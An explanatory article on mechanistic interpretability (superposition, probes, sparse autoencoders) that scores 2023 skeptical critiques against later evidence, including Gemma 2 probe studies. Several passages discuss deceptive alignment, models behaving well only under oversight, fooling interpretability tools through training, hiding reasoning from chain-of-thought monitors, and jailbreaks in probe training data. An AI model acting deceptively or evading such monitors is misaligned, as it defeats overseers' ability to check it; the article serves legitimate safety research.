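# Skeptical predictions about mechanistic interpretability and how they fared

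## What interpretability tools do and what they were meant to achieve

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Those computations come from training, which adjusts the network's millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are good, so nobody knows quite how the resulting system works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's ambition as a complete account of the computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode. Many researchers in the field hoped that such an account would make advanced AI safer. In 2023 several critics predicted that simpler methods would do the practical jobs at least as well and that most of the promised safety benefits would not arrive. Checking those predictions requires knowing roughly how the tools work, what the simpler methods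 are, and which benefits the field had promised.

### Features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Nearly every tool described below works on one such list, treated as a vector x. A neuron is a single position in the list.

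Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. This makes them harder to interpret than neurons that respond to only one thing. Image models contain some neurons that respond to curves and little else, but such specific neurons seem to be rare in language models.

The usual explanation starts from features, which are roughly properties of the input, such as "this text is in French". On this view a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

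x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot then all be at right angles to each other, so some of them overlap.

Two dimensions and three features are enough to see what happens. Let the features be French text, program code and the mention of a dog, and set their directions 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use as a worked example:

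- French: d₁ = (1, 0)
- code: d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- dog: d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. A text that is French with strength 1 and has neither of the other properties gives the vector (1, 0) and the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, caused by the overlap between the features' directions. Networks routinely apply an operation called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and here it gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. When French and code are both present at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These readings identify the right features but give half their actual strengths. When all three features are present at equal strength, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that text from one with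 none of the three properties.

Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that ordinary training can produce it. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. They also considered three working definitions of "feature" without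 committing firmly to any.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, an investigator has to find the directions, and can do so with labelled examples or without them.

A linear probe needs labels. A researcher collects texts, marks each one as French or not, records the activation vector for each, and fits a linear classifier:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

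The vector w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and the sigmoid σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. This is ordinary logistic regression, which long predates language models. A probe tests for one property, which the researcher must choose in advance. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. Bereska and Gavves place probing under concept-based interpretability, an approach related to mechanistic interpretability that starts with a human concept and looks for it inside the model. Probes can therefore serve as a simpler rival to mechanistic methods, although they also examine a model's internals.

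A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train on activation vectors from the model under study, and its task is to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes the coefficients and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

Here E and D are matrices, e and c are constant vectors, and each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. The entries of z are called latents. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second (the sparsity penalty) discourages the use of many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few latents on each input. The dictionary has far more directions than the vector it describes has entries. One SAE used in *Are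 Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 on average are nonzero at a time. To interpret a latent, researchers or language models read the texts on which it is strongest and write a short description. One latent in that SAE corresponds to mentions of living rooms. The term "latent" leaves open whether these entries match the features that the model itself uses, which the method has to establish.

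SAE latents can also be the inputs to a classifier, called an SAE probe. Kantamneni and colleagues build one by picking the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative training examples (k is 16 or 128 in their main tests) and fitting logistic regression to only those latents.

The three-feature example shows how the two classifiers differ. Suppose a text produces x = (1.2, 0.3), and the question is whether it is French. The classifier weights here are invented; in practice training would supply them. A linear probe with w = (3, 1) and b = −2 computes

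3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.3 − 2 = 1.9, and σ(1.9) = 0.87,

so it classifies the text as French with probability 87 percent. Now take an SAE whose dictionary consists of the three directions above, with its constants at zero. The readings for code and dog are negative, so the latents come out as (1.2, 0, 0). An SAE probe that relies on the French latent, with weight 4 and constant −2, computes

4 × 1.2 − 2 = 2.8, and σ(2.8) = 0.94.

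Both classifiers give the same answer, but from different information. The SAE reconstructs the vector as (1.2, 0), with a squared error of 0.09, so the SAE probe never receives the 0.3 in the second position, which the linear probe used. The SAE probe has lost useful information if the 0.3 carried real information about French, but it has avoided learning a spurious pattern if the 0.3 reflected an accident of the training texts.

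Hopes for SAE probes rested on the latter possibility. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that readable, concept-level inputs should help most when labelled examples are few, imbalanced or partly mislabelled, because an ordinary probe can then easily fit noise.

### Steering, baselines and scores

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest method adds a multiple of a direction, x′ = x + αd; with an SAE, one can instead hold a latent at a chosen value. In the toy example, adding the code direction with α = 2 turns (1.2, 0.3) into roughly (0.2, 2.03). This raises the reading for code from 0 to about 1.66, as intended, but it also lowers the reading for French from 1.2 to 0.2, an unintended effect of the overlap between the two directions. A fair test of steering therefore has to measure the behaviour one wants to change, the behaviours one wants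 to keep, and the model's general competence at several values of α.

A baseline is the simpler method that a new tool must beat on the same task with the same resources. For detecting a named property, the usual baseline is a linear probe. For changing what a model does, it is often a prompt, an instruction written into the model's input. These comparisons need a downstream task, such as flagging toxic messages, where success can be defined without mentioning interpretability. Reconstruction error doesn't qualify because it only measures how closely an SAE reproduces the model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues note that most earlier work judged SAEs by such proxies because nobody has a true list of a language model's concepts to check the latents against.

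Classifiers are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a classifier that detects French gives two French texts scores of 0.87 and 0.40, and two English texts scores of 0.55 and 0.10. The French text has the higher score in three of the four French-English pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't require choosing a threshold above which to classify an example as positive.

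A score also depends on the test data. Out-of-distribution tests use data that differ systematically from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues created such tests by, for instance, changing the language of the texts or using cartoon characters where the training examples had historical figures. These tests are often the most important ones for safety, because a monitor on a deployed model will receive inputs unlike any that its developers labelled.

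### Twenty theories of impact

A theory of impact is an account of how a line of research would reduce the risks of AI. The claim that interpretability helps us understand models becomes a theory of impact only when someone specifies who would use that understanding, when, and what they would do differently.

*A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) is the standard collection of arguments for how interpretability research would reduce existential risk. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, posted it on the AI Alignment Forum in March 2022. He gathered arguments he had heard, several of them from an earlier post by Evan Hubinger on the views of Chris Olah, a founder of the field. The list has twenty arguments, although Nanda gave the number as nineteen in his introduction. They fall loosely into five groups, and Nanda wrote that he had not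 thought hard about his own categories and that some overlap substantially. In the table, "misaligned" describes a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Family | Numbers in Nanda's list | How interpretability would reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | 3, 4, 16, 19 | Developers, perhaps with the help of other AIs, inspect a model for misalignment or deception and stop its training or withhold its release if they find any. |
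| Scientific understanding | 1, 2, 6, 14, 17 | Researchers learn why models misbehave, whether the failures they fear actually occur, and how future systems will differ from present ones. |
| Training | 7, 8, 9, 18, 20 | Developers use information about a model's internals to correct it while it is still learning. |
| Coordination and norms | 5, 10, 11, 12, 13 | Companies, regulators and the research community find it easier to trust one another, or to demand safety of one another, once they can examine each other's systems. |
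| Extracting knowledge | 15 | People read off what a model has learned and act on it themselves, so that they need not let the model act. |

These entries vary greatly in substance. Number 14 is only a hunch that understanding black boxes must help somehow. Number 4, auditing for deception, is much more specific, and Nanda thought it might work even without a full understanding of the model, since investigators could inspect a sample of its parts. He had a small discussion group rate the theories out of ten. Help for other alignment research (number 1) was rated highest, followed by auditing for deception and auditing in general, and trust between rival developers (number 5) was rated lowest. Nanda warned readers not to take these ratings seriously.

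The group disagreed about whether to use interpretability tools to audit models or to train them. Nanda preferred audits because he expected that training a model to look good under an interpretability tool would eventually make the tool unreliable. Others preferred training. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* that audits have no obvious path to success, because an audit changes nothing if the model is fine, and if the model is dangerous, its developer holds it back while someone else builds another. A year later he added that he had undersold audits, since a developer known to audit deeply gives its rivals less reason to race. Supporters of interpretability therefore disagreed about which of its benefits were plausible well before critics went through the list and rejected most of it.

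### From circuits to dictionaries

In early 2023 the field was mostly working on things other than training SAEs. Nanda's interview that February on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, covered transformer circuits, induction heads and grokking. A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. Induction heads are components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and grokking is a network's late and sudden move from memorising its training examples to solving the general problem.

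This was slow work on small models, and people did most of it by hand. A much-cited 2022 study traced how GPT-2 small, a weak model even then, completes a sentence with "Mary" when "John" would be wrong. Segerie (2023), in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, observed that the analysis covers a single token and does not explain why the model considers those two names. Researchers studying induction heads in a two-layer model refined their hypothesis four times before it recovered 86 percent of the model's performance, measured by its training loss.

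Segerie's August 2023 essay mentions that Anthropic was trying out dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, in its interim updates of May and July. He doubted that it would succeed. One hope behind it was enumerative safety, the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking them for dangerous ones. Superposition makes this impossible to do neuron by neuron, and SAEs seemed to offer a way around that problem.

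Within two months of the essay, Cunningham and colleagues and then Bricken and colleagues published SAEs for language models with latents that people could readily understand. Kantamneni and colleagues credit these two papers with prompting a large body of work on better reconstruction, more efficient training, known defects and benchmarks. SAEs became the field's main programme. The main critiques of 2023 therefore came before the tool that would supply most of the later evidence. By 2024, Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a public set of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the Claude latents were ever active, and Google DeepMind cautioned in the Gemma Scope release that 30 million latents would not prove that 30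 million features exist.

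## What the critics of 2023 claimed, and how to score it

Three texts from 2023 contain most of the skeptical case. Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who works on interpretability, published a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence in February. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* followed in August. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue from December, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris put their doubts to Neel Nanda, with Oliver Habryka as moderator. None of these critics wanted the research to stop. Segerie thought that some researchers should keep working on it, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris considered it a reasonable bet for part of the available resources.

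### Casper's complaints and his rule

Casper's first criticism of circuit analysis, as AI safety researchers then practised it, was that results were cherry-picked. Feature visualisation is a method that generates an image to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The best-known paper on it showed images with recognisable cats, foxes and car bonnets, but Casper found typical examples from a public collection much harder to read. The paper also checked its interpretation of one neuron against the real photographs that excited that neuron most, so he asked why researchers shouldn't simply use the photographs. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues had asked people to predict a neuron's responses using either generated images or photographs, and people did better with the photographs. A reader objected that generated images can show which aspect of similar photographs a neuron responds to.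 Casper accepted this but still wanted the benefit measured on a task.

Casper also complained that researchers studied toy tasks without explaining why they had picked them. A person can guess how a program would solve a toy task, so it is easy to propose a mechanism and then confirm it. But people use neural networks for problems that nobody can write a program to solve. He therefore expected the failures that matter in advanced systems to have mechanisms that are much harder to guess.

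This is also why the work depended so heavily on human effort. In May 2023 Casper told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that mechanistic research involves proposing a hypothesis about the computation and then testing how well it fits. He thought researchers were making progress on testing. But proposing a hypothesis seemed to him about as hard as getting a computer to write a program from a specification, infer one from examples of its inputs and outputs, or translate one into another language. Computer scientists have long struggled with all of these. Filan replied that an investigator has the specification, the examples and the network's weights all at once. Casper agreed that this helps in practice, but he knew of no result showing that it removes the difficulty.

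He therefore predicted that rigorous work on large networks would need a lot of automation, and told Filan that "people can hold me accountable to this at any point in the future". A reader of his February posts had already suggested a weaker requirement, under which people could stay involved as long as their labour grew far more slowly than the network.

Casper's last complaint was that mechanistic research had produced no tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He named three things a useful tool might do: predict how a model will handle new inputs, control the model through edits to its parameters, or replace it with a simpler reverse-engineered program. He thought all methods should be judged by the same standard. If a circuit analysis and a well-chosen test set both reveal that a classifier is biased, the circuit analysis gets no extra credit for being harder or more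 interesting.

Casper's forecast was cautious. He wrote that mechanistic approaches "might" not compete well once rigorous benchmarks existed, and that he would welcome being proven wrong. He told Filan that mechanistic interpretability is one of the few methods that could expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. He didn't dispute the value of basic research, but he wanted more effort to go into practical tasks, partly because they show more clearly whether the field is making progress.

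### Segerie's broader attack

Segerie deliberately went further. He opened *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* by saying that he "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong", so that readers could dispute precise points. He also warned that nobody held some of the ideas he was attacking. He said he was most confident about auditing for deception, enumerative safety, and the merits of other research. His claims on those topics should be tested most strictly, because his disclaimer applies least to them.

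Segerie mainly argued that people who want to achieve something with interpretability would probably do better without it. He applied this above all to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is under oversight. He could not see how Nanda's idea of inspecting a sample of a model's parts would help if the sample consisted of circuits like the one that completes a sentence with "Mary". He cited Evan Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer any way to address deception. He judged that the field had reached the second level and had already met negative results at the fourth.

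Segerie also used Hubinger's argument that a model which has never had an opportunity to seize power need not contain any plan for seizing it, so there may be nothing to find until the opportunity comes. He thought that if DeepMind were to announce that day that it had discovered deception in a language model, it would far more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone.

Segerie thought enumerative safety was doomed because no feature is dangerous in itself. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model may simply be good at recognising guns. He worried about high-level abilities, such as hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, which draw on many harmless features. Situational awareness probably includes knowing the date and what the user needs, and removing those features would make the product worse. He added that tools already existed to label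 the neurons of vision models automatically, but that they had not changed how anyone makes vision systems safer.

Segerie also claimed, more briefly, that interpretability mostly explained phenomena people had already found by other means, as with grokking, and that it had taught people very little about the world outside the model. He added that no developer was publicly known to use it in a production system like ChatGPT. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion measured how close an image's numerical representation was to those of banned concepts, and Segerie took this as a sign that interpretability had nothing more convenient to offer.

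Instead of interpretability, Segerie recommended reading a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before it answers. He doubted that a network could plan a takeover in one pass from input to output, so he expected the first systems near human level to do much of their planning in English, where people could monitor it. He took this idea from Fabien Roger, who gave his hypotheses about such readable reasoning a 20 percent chance of being true, while Segerie gave them about 60 percent.

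He also worried that interpretability would help developers build more capable models before it helped anyone make them safe. His first example was architectures that drew on the discovery of induction heads. His second was a method for running models faster that closely resembles the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional predictions at its middle layers. The second example is weak evidence because, as he noted, the paper on the faster method does not cite the logit lens.

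### How much of a model must an explanation cover?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris gave the debate a number. Researchers can test an explanation of a model, or of one of its parts, by putting in its place a stand-in that follows the explanation and measuring how much worse the model predicts text:

fraction explained = (L₀ − Lₑ) / (L₀ − Lₘ)

Here Lₘ is the loss of the intact model, Lₑ is the loss when the explanation replaces the part it explains, and L₀ is the loss when something trivial replaces that part, such as its average output. For a whole model, the trivial replacement could be a table of word frequencies. Suppose this table has a loss of 7.0 and the full model has a loss of 2.0 (both numbers are invented). An explanation with a loss of 2.1 then accounts for 4.9 of the 5.0-point difference, or 98 percent.

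Greenblatt and colleagues discussed his rough estimate that an explanation that scores below 98 percent loses at least as much performance as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could therefore miss everything that makes the newer model more capable, and perhaps everything that makes it more dangerous. He put the threshold for large models at around 99 percent.

Actual explanations fell far short of this. Nanda's best example was a single attention head in GPT-2 small that reduces the model's tendency to repeat earlier words. His students could account for 77 percent of its effect, or 30 to 40 percent with a more specific explanation. Shlegeris guessed that code performing strict induction would recover 10 to 20 percent of what induction heads contribute, and Greenblatt thought this agreed with their team's experiments. In a comment on *Against almost every theory of impact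 of interpretability*, Greenblatt had also estimated that a successful explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 200,000 pages, even if it were a thousandth of the model's size.

Nanda was not convinced that the standard had to be so high. He thought the differences that matter for safety lie in a few places where a better model gets something right, and that one can understand those without understanding everything. He also suspected that the experiments caused some of the performance loss, since replacing one part of a network puts the rest into a state that did not occur in training. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this when the explanation of the network might be wrong. Rohin Shah commented that he also doubted that practical benefits required 99 percent.

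The standard an explanation should meet depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to show that a model contains nothing dangerous has to worry about whatever the explanation leaves out, while someone looking for the cause of one known fault does not. Later in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt drew a similar distinction between ruling out deceptive alignment (also called scheming) and demonstrating it. He argued that deceptive alignment could be in the part left unexplained, and that even a complete, readable program could produce it through interactions between parts that look harmless individually. He therefore doubted that mechanistic evidence would ever lower his odds of deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would take someone from 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) to about 2.4 percent (1 to 40), which is a large change but no guarantee.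 He thought it could be much easier to show that a model is deceptive, because mechanistic tools might help to construct inputs on which it misbehaves.

Even there, the tools would compete with other methods. Habryka imagined asking a model an innocuous question and seeing its neurons for murder and deception activate. Another participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* replied that training a probe for murder and deception and monitoring it would be more effective. Nanda agreed that this was the obvious thing to try first, although he would trust an SAE latent somewhat more if one could be found.

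Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, described in the comments a case where a probe should fail. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model considers a statement true, but in all the labelled examples the true statements are also the ones people believe. A probe that fits these labels may have learned to detect either property. Marks proposed finding all the internal features that fit the labels, then either accepting a statement only if every feature indicates that it is true, or discarding the features that depend on the model's reasoning about people. He pointed to an experiment on an image model in which researchers worked out roughly which attention heads responded to misleading cues. They disabled those heads and got a classifier that generalised better, without improving the labels.

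Greenblatt found the idea reasonable but doubted that it would work in practice. He worried that researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no way to tell which is the right one. He also thought that researchers could inspect the connections of an ordinary probe in the same way. The two still agreed that mechanistic tools have their best chance of outperforming probes when the available labels cannot separate the property of interest from something that accompanies it.

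### What defenders answered

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most-upvoted reply to Segerie, calling the essay "the wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research". He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was enough reason to pursue it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing it.

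Ngo's argument is a good answer to Segerie's demand for a convincing story that leads from today's research to reduced risk, since a young science may be unable to supply one. It has much less force against checkable claims, such as whether a simpler method does the same job better today. His examples are also sciences that we already know succeeded, and the same defence would have applied early on to sciences that never did. Shlegeris took a middle position in the dialogue. He wanted a field to have either a worked-out path to impact or steadily improving results on some task.

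Shah defended interpretability research more concretely in a comment under *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. He saw it as a bet on new capabilities for safety work, such as letting one AI criticise another's internal reasoning in a debate. He favoured testing the tools on downstream tasks because researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at them and discover their mistake, not because he expected the tools to beat other methods yet. He also pointed out that two of Segerie's objections apply to any method for building aligned models: that the work could increase capabilities, and that training against a tool teaches a model to fool it. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought much of the essay amounted to calling existing work unimpressive, and replied that people can do better work.

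A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, addressed the objections of principle. One is that a network could in theory hide its deception as securely as a cipher hides a message. The reply granted this, but pointed out that training produces a special class of programs that are much less obfuscated. It also granted that nobody is likely to understand a large model down to the last neuron. But deception is a large-scale behaviour, so it may be possible to recognise it without tracking every small component, much as an engineer can assess a bridge without tracking its atoms. The reply offered these as plausible stories and gave none of them more than even odds. They are enough to rebut a claim that interpretability cannot work, but not Segerie's claim that other methods will probably work better.

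The defenders conceded a good deal. Nanda agreed in the opening exchange of *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that the field was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. He was also pessimistic about enumerative safety, which he thought would require explaining about 99.9 percent of a model. Shah shared that pessimism, and Demski agreed with Segerie's criticism of the idea, at least for the version Segerie attacked. If the critics turn out to be right about enumerative safety, several of their opponents will have been right about it too.

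### Eight claims to check

The table condenses the critiques into eight claims. "Description" means a claim about the field in 2023, and "principle" means an argument that doesn't depend on the state of the tools.

| | Claim | Author and wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tools lose to simple baselines. | Segerie: "it is probably better to do it without it". Casper: "we might find that MI approaches don't compete well" | Description (Segerie); hedged forecast (Casper) |
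| 2 | Analysis by hand does not scale without automation. | Casper: it "might always fail to scale because of this dependency on hypothesis generation" | Forecast |
| 3 | Nobody uses the tools in production models. | Segerie: "No interpretability technique is yet publicly known to have been used in production" | Description |
| 4 | People find deception by behavioural means. | Segerie: "Auditing deception with interp is out of reach" | Description, with no stated end date |
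| 5 | Listing a model's features does not make it safe. | Segerie: "Determining the dangerousness of a feature is a mis-specified problem" | Principle |
| 6 | Interpretability neither predicts future systems nor yields new knowledge. | Segerie: "Interp is not a good predictor of future systems". He also called it "mostly useless for discovering facts about the world" | Description, with a forecast that little new knowledge will come |
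| 7 | Reading a model's written reasoning works better. | Segerie: "way easier to monitor this chain-of-Thought than probing into the models' internals" | Forecast |
| 8 | The work aids capabilities. | Segerie: "Using successfully interp for safety could certainly prove useful for capabilities" | Forecast, with examples from 2023 |

How much credit a claim can earn depends on whether it is read as a description or a forecast. Claims 1 and 3 were largely uncontroversial as descriptions of 2023, as Nanda accepted. They become interesting when treated as forecasts and checked against later years. Segerie didn't always predict that his claims would stay true, so one that later stopped being true may still have described 2023 correctly. None of the claims came with a deadline, and the only probability given alongside them was Segerie's 60 percent for readable reasoning. Casper put numbers on some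 of his expectations only in 2024.

### The scoring rule

Each claim gets one of four verdicts, according to the evidence available by October 2026:

- **Borne out:** the claim held in the sense its author gave it, and the best evidence includes tests that it could have failed.
- **Partly borne out:** it held for some tasks, tools or years and failed for others, or one half of a double claim held.
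- **Contradicted:** good evidence points the other way.
- **Undecided:** nobody has run a suitable test, or the tests conflict.

The evidence needed to refute a claim depends on its wording. A single documented case refutes a claim that no technique is in use, but a claim that other methods are "probably" better is refuted only if mechanistic tools win a substantial share of fair comparisons.

| | What would count for the claim | What would count against it |
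|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simpler methods match or beat mechanistic tools on most tasks, given the same data and effort. | Mechanistic tools repeatedly beat well-tuned baselines, for instance where labels are misleading. |
| 2 | Analyses of large models rely on software or AI systems to generate hypotheses. | People explain the behaviour of large models mostly by hand, with effort that grows slowly. |
| 3 | Developers publish tools and papers but report no use on the models they sell. | A developer documents such a use, with enough detail to show what the tool did. |
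| 4 | Prompts, behavioural tests and transcripts reveal the known cases first. | Internal tools reveal deception that a comparable behavioural search missed. |
| 5 | Long lists of features exist, and still nobody can infer from them that a model is safe. | Someone rules out a dangerous behaviour from such a list, and later tests agree. |
| 6 | Researchers go on explaining abilities after others observe them, and experts learn nothing new from a model's internals. | An analysis of internals foretells an ability, or teaches experts a fact that they can confirm. |
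| 7 | Monitors that read the reasoning catch more misbehaviour than monitors of activations on the same cases. | Models leave their real reasons out of the text, and monitors of activations catch what readers miss. |
| 8 | Developers credit interpretability findings for models that are better or cheaper to run. | Years of published findings lead to no such gains. |

The last claim is hard to refute, because Segerie said only that successful interpretability "could" help capabilities. A lack of gains so far would weaken it without disproving it. The claim about listing features is also hard to score, because repeated failures could mean either that the idea is misconceived, as Segerie argued, or that it is good but the tools are immature. Segerie has since graded his own essay claim by claim. His grades are evidence of what he now believes, but even where he has changed his mind, they don't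 settle whether the original claim was right.

Under Casper's rule, the simpler method in every comparison gets the same data and as much tuning time as the mechanistic tool. The score also has to come from the task. The skeptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* were willing to be impressed by a mediocre explanation if it led to, say, a new way around a model's refusals, but they would have credited that use and ignored the percentage explained.

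Tests with planted flaws need careful interpretation when they are used to judge whether a tool can detect deception. The same skeptics pointed out that a flaw planted using only ordinary training on examples may be much easier to find than deception that arose by itself. People who are free to plant the flaw by any method can hide it from the particular tool being tested, even if that tool would have caught deception that arose naturally. These tests therefore count in the verdicts, but less than cases that nobody planted.

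SAEs can fail without mechanistic interpretability as a whole failing, because they are only one way of dealing with one difficulty, superposition. If SAE probes do worse than linear probes, SAEs have no advantage in detecting properties that someone has already named and labelled. They may still help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for, and circuit analysis may succeed where they fail. Their failures matter more than a side project's would, because the field put so much of its effort into them. They would count against the field as a whole if other mechanistic methods failed at the same tasks.

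How to score a success also depends on what each critic claimed. Greenblatt defined mechanistic interpretability as work that builds up from small components to an overall understanding, and he expected simpler uses of a model's internals to be more promising. Segerie wrote about interpretability in general and treated probing as part of it. If a linear probe catches a deceptive model, the result counts against Segerie's broad claim and supports Greenblatt's narrower one.

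## Controlled comparisons: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Supporters of sparse autoencoders expected them to beat linear probes at detecting a specified property because a linear probe has thousands of weights and can easily fit noise and spurious correlations in its training data. Enough examples make the noise unimportant, but they don't remove correlations that hold throughout the dataset and not elsewhere. For example, if every question in a dataset is harmless, a question mark predicts harmlessness in that dataset but may not in real use.

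An SAE probe that uses only a few latents has much less freedom than a linear probe. Suppose harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a latent for each. A probe limited to a handful of latents should then select those and have no capacity left to fit irrelevant features such as punctuation. Researchers therefore expected SAE probes to do better out of distribution, but expected linear probes to do at least as well on familiar data because they train on labels for exactly that task. Linear probes generalised better in both of the early 2025 studies that tested this.

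### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The label depends on what the user wants, so a harmful request still counts as harmful when a jailbreak (text added to get round a model's refusals) makes the model comply.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution data came from other collections, including one of prompts that sound toxic but are harmless. To make both sets harder, the team added four jailbreaks to harmful requests in the training data and kept two different ones for the out-of-distribution test. They also turned other harmful-looking texts into innocent tasks, such as counting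 the words, and reserved some of these tasks for the test. This gave them 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where results were most reliable. The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution.

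The best single latent did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit even the training data, although it came close to the probe in some out-of-distribution tests. Probes with several latents did better. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that fitting the training set took about 20 latents, but in their detailed results they write that five or more "largely" close the gap to the linear probe. Both statements can be true if five latents achieve most of the improvement and about 20 are needed for a nearly complete fit. A small gap still remained, and it was larger out of distribution, where the team had expected SAE probes to have the advantage.

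The team worried that the SAEs were a poor match for the task because they had been trained on general text, not conversations. It trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe. Further variations, such as resetting some latents before fine-tuning or including the probe's prompts in the SAE's training data, made no clear difference.

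To locate the problem, the team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector. The probe was no longer limited to a few latents, so any remaining loss must come from what the SAE leaves out or distorts. The table shows how far the score fell compared with a probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | New data from the same distribution | Out of distribution |
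|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these differences are in AUROC, like the study's other scores, then out of distribution the probe on the original activations ranks a harmless message above a harmful one in at most about one pair in a thousand, and the probes on the reconstructions do so in about one pair in 20 or 25. The loss is tiny on in-distribution data, so a researcher who tested only on that data would have concluded that the SAE preserves the relevant information.

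Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. It may be simple, but the SAE may have learned the component concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the SAE may represent spurious cues as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the real cues. They guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. This result and similar findings elsewhere led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

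### A pool of methods on 113 datasets

The study by Kantamneni and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, covered many more tasks. It used 113 datasets to test, for example, whether probes could predict if a headline ran on the front page, if one sentence follows from another or if a historical figure was a politician. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, as DeepMind's did. The two studies share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

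Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has other methods. Their imaginary practitioner starts with five: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the practitioner chooses the method with the best validation score and uses it on the test data. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes added to the options and compared the test scores. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting whichever does best on the test data and crediting it with an advantage that nobody could have exploited in advance.

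With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding a method can lower the test score because a good validation score is sometimes luck. The authors acknowledge that including several SAE probes creates more chances for such luck, but the best SAE probe also did worse than the best baseline in a direct comparison.

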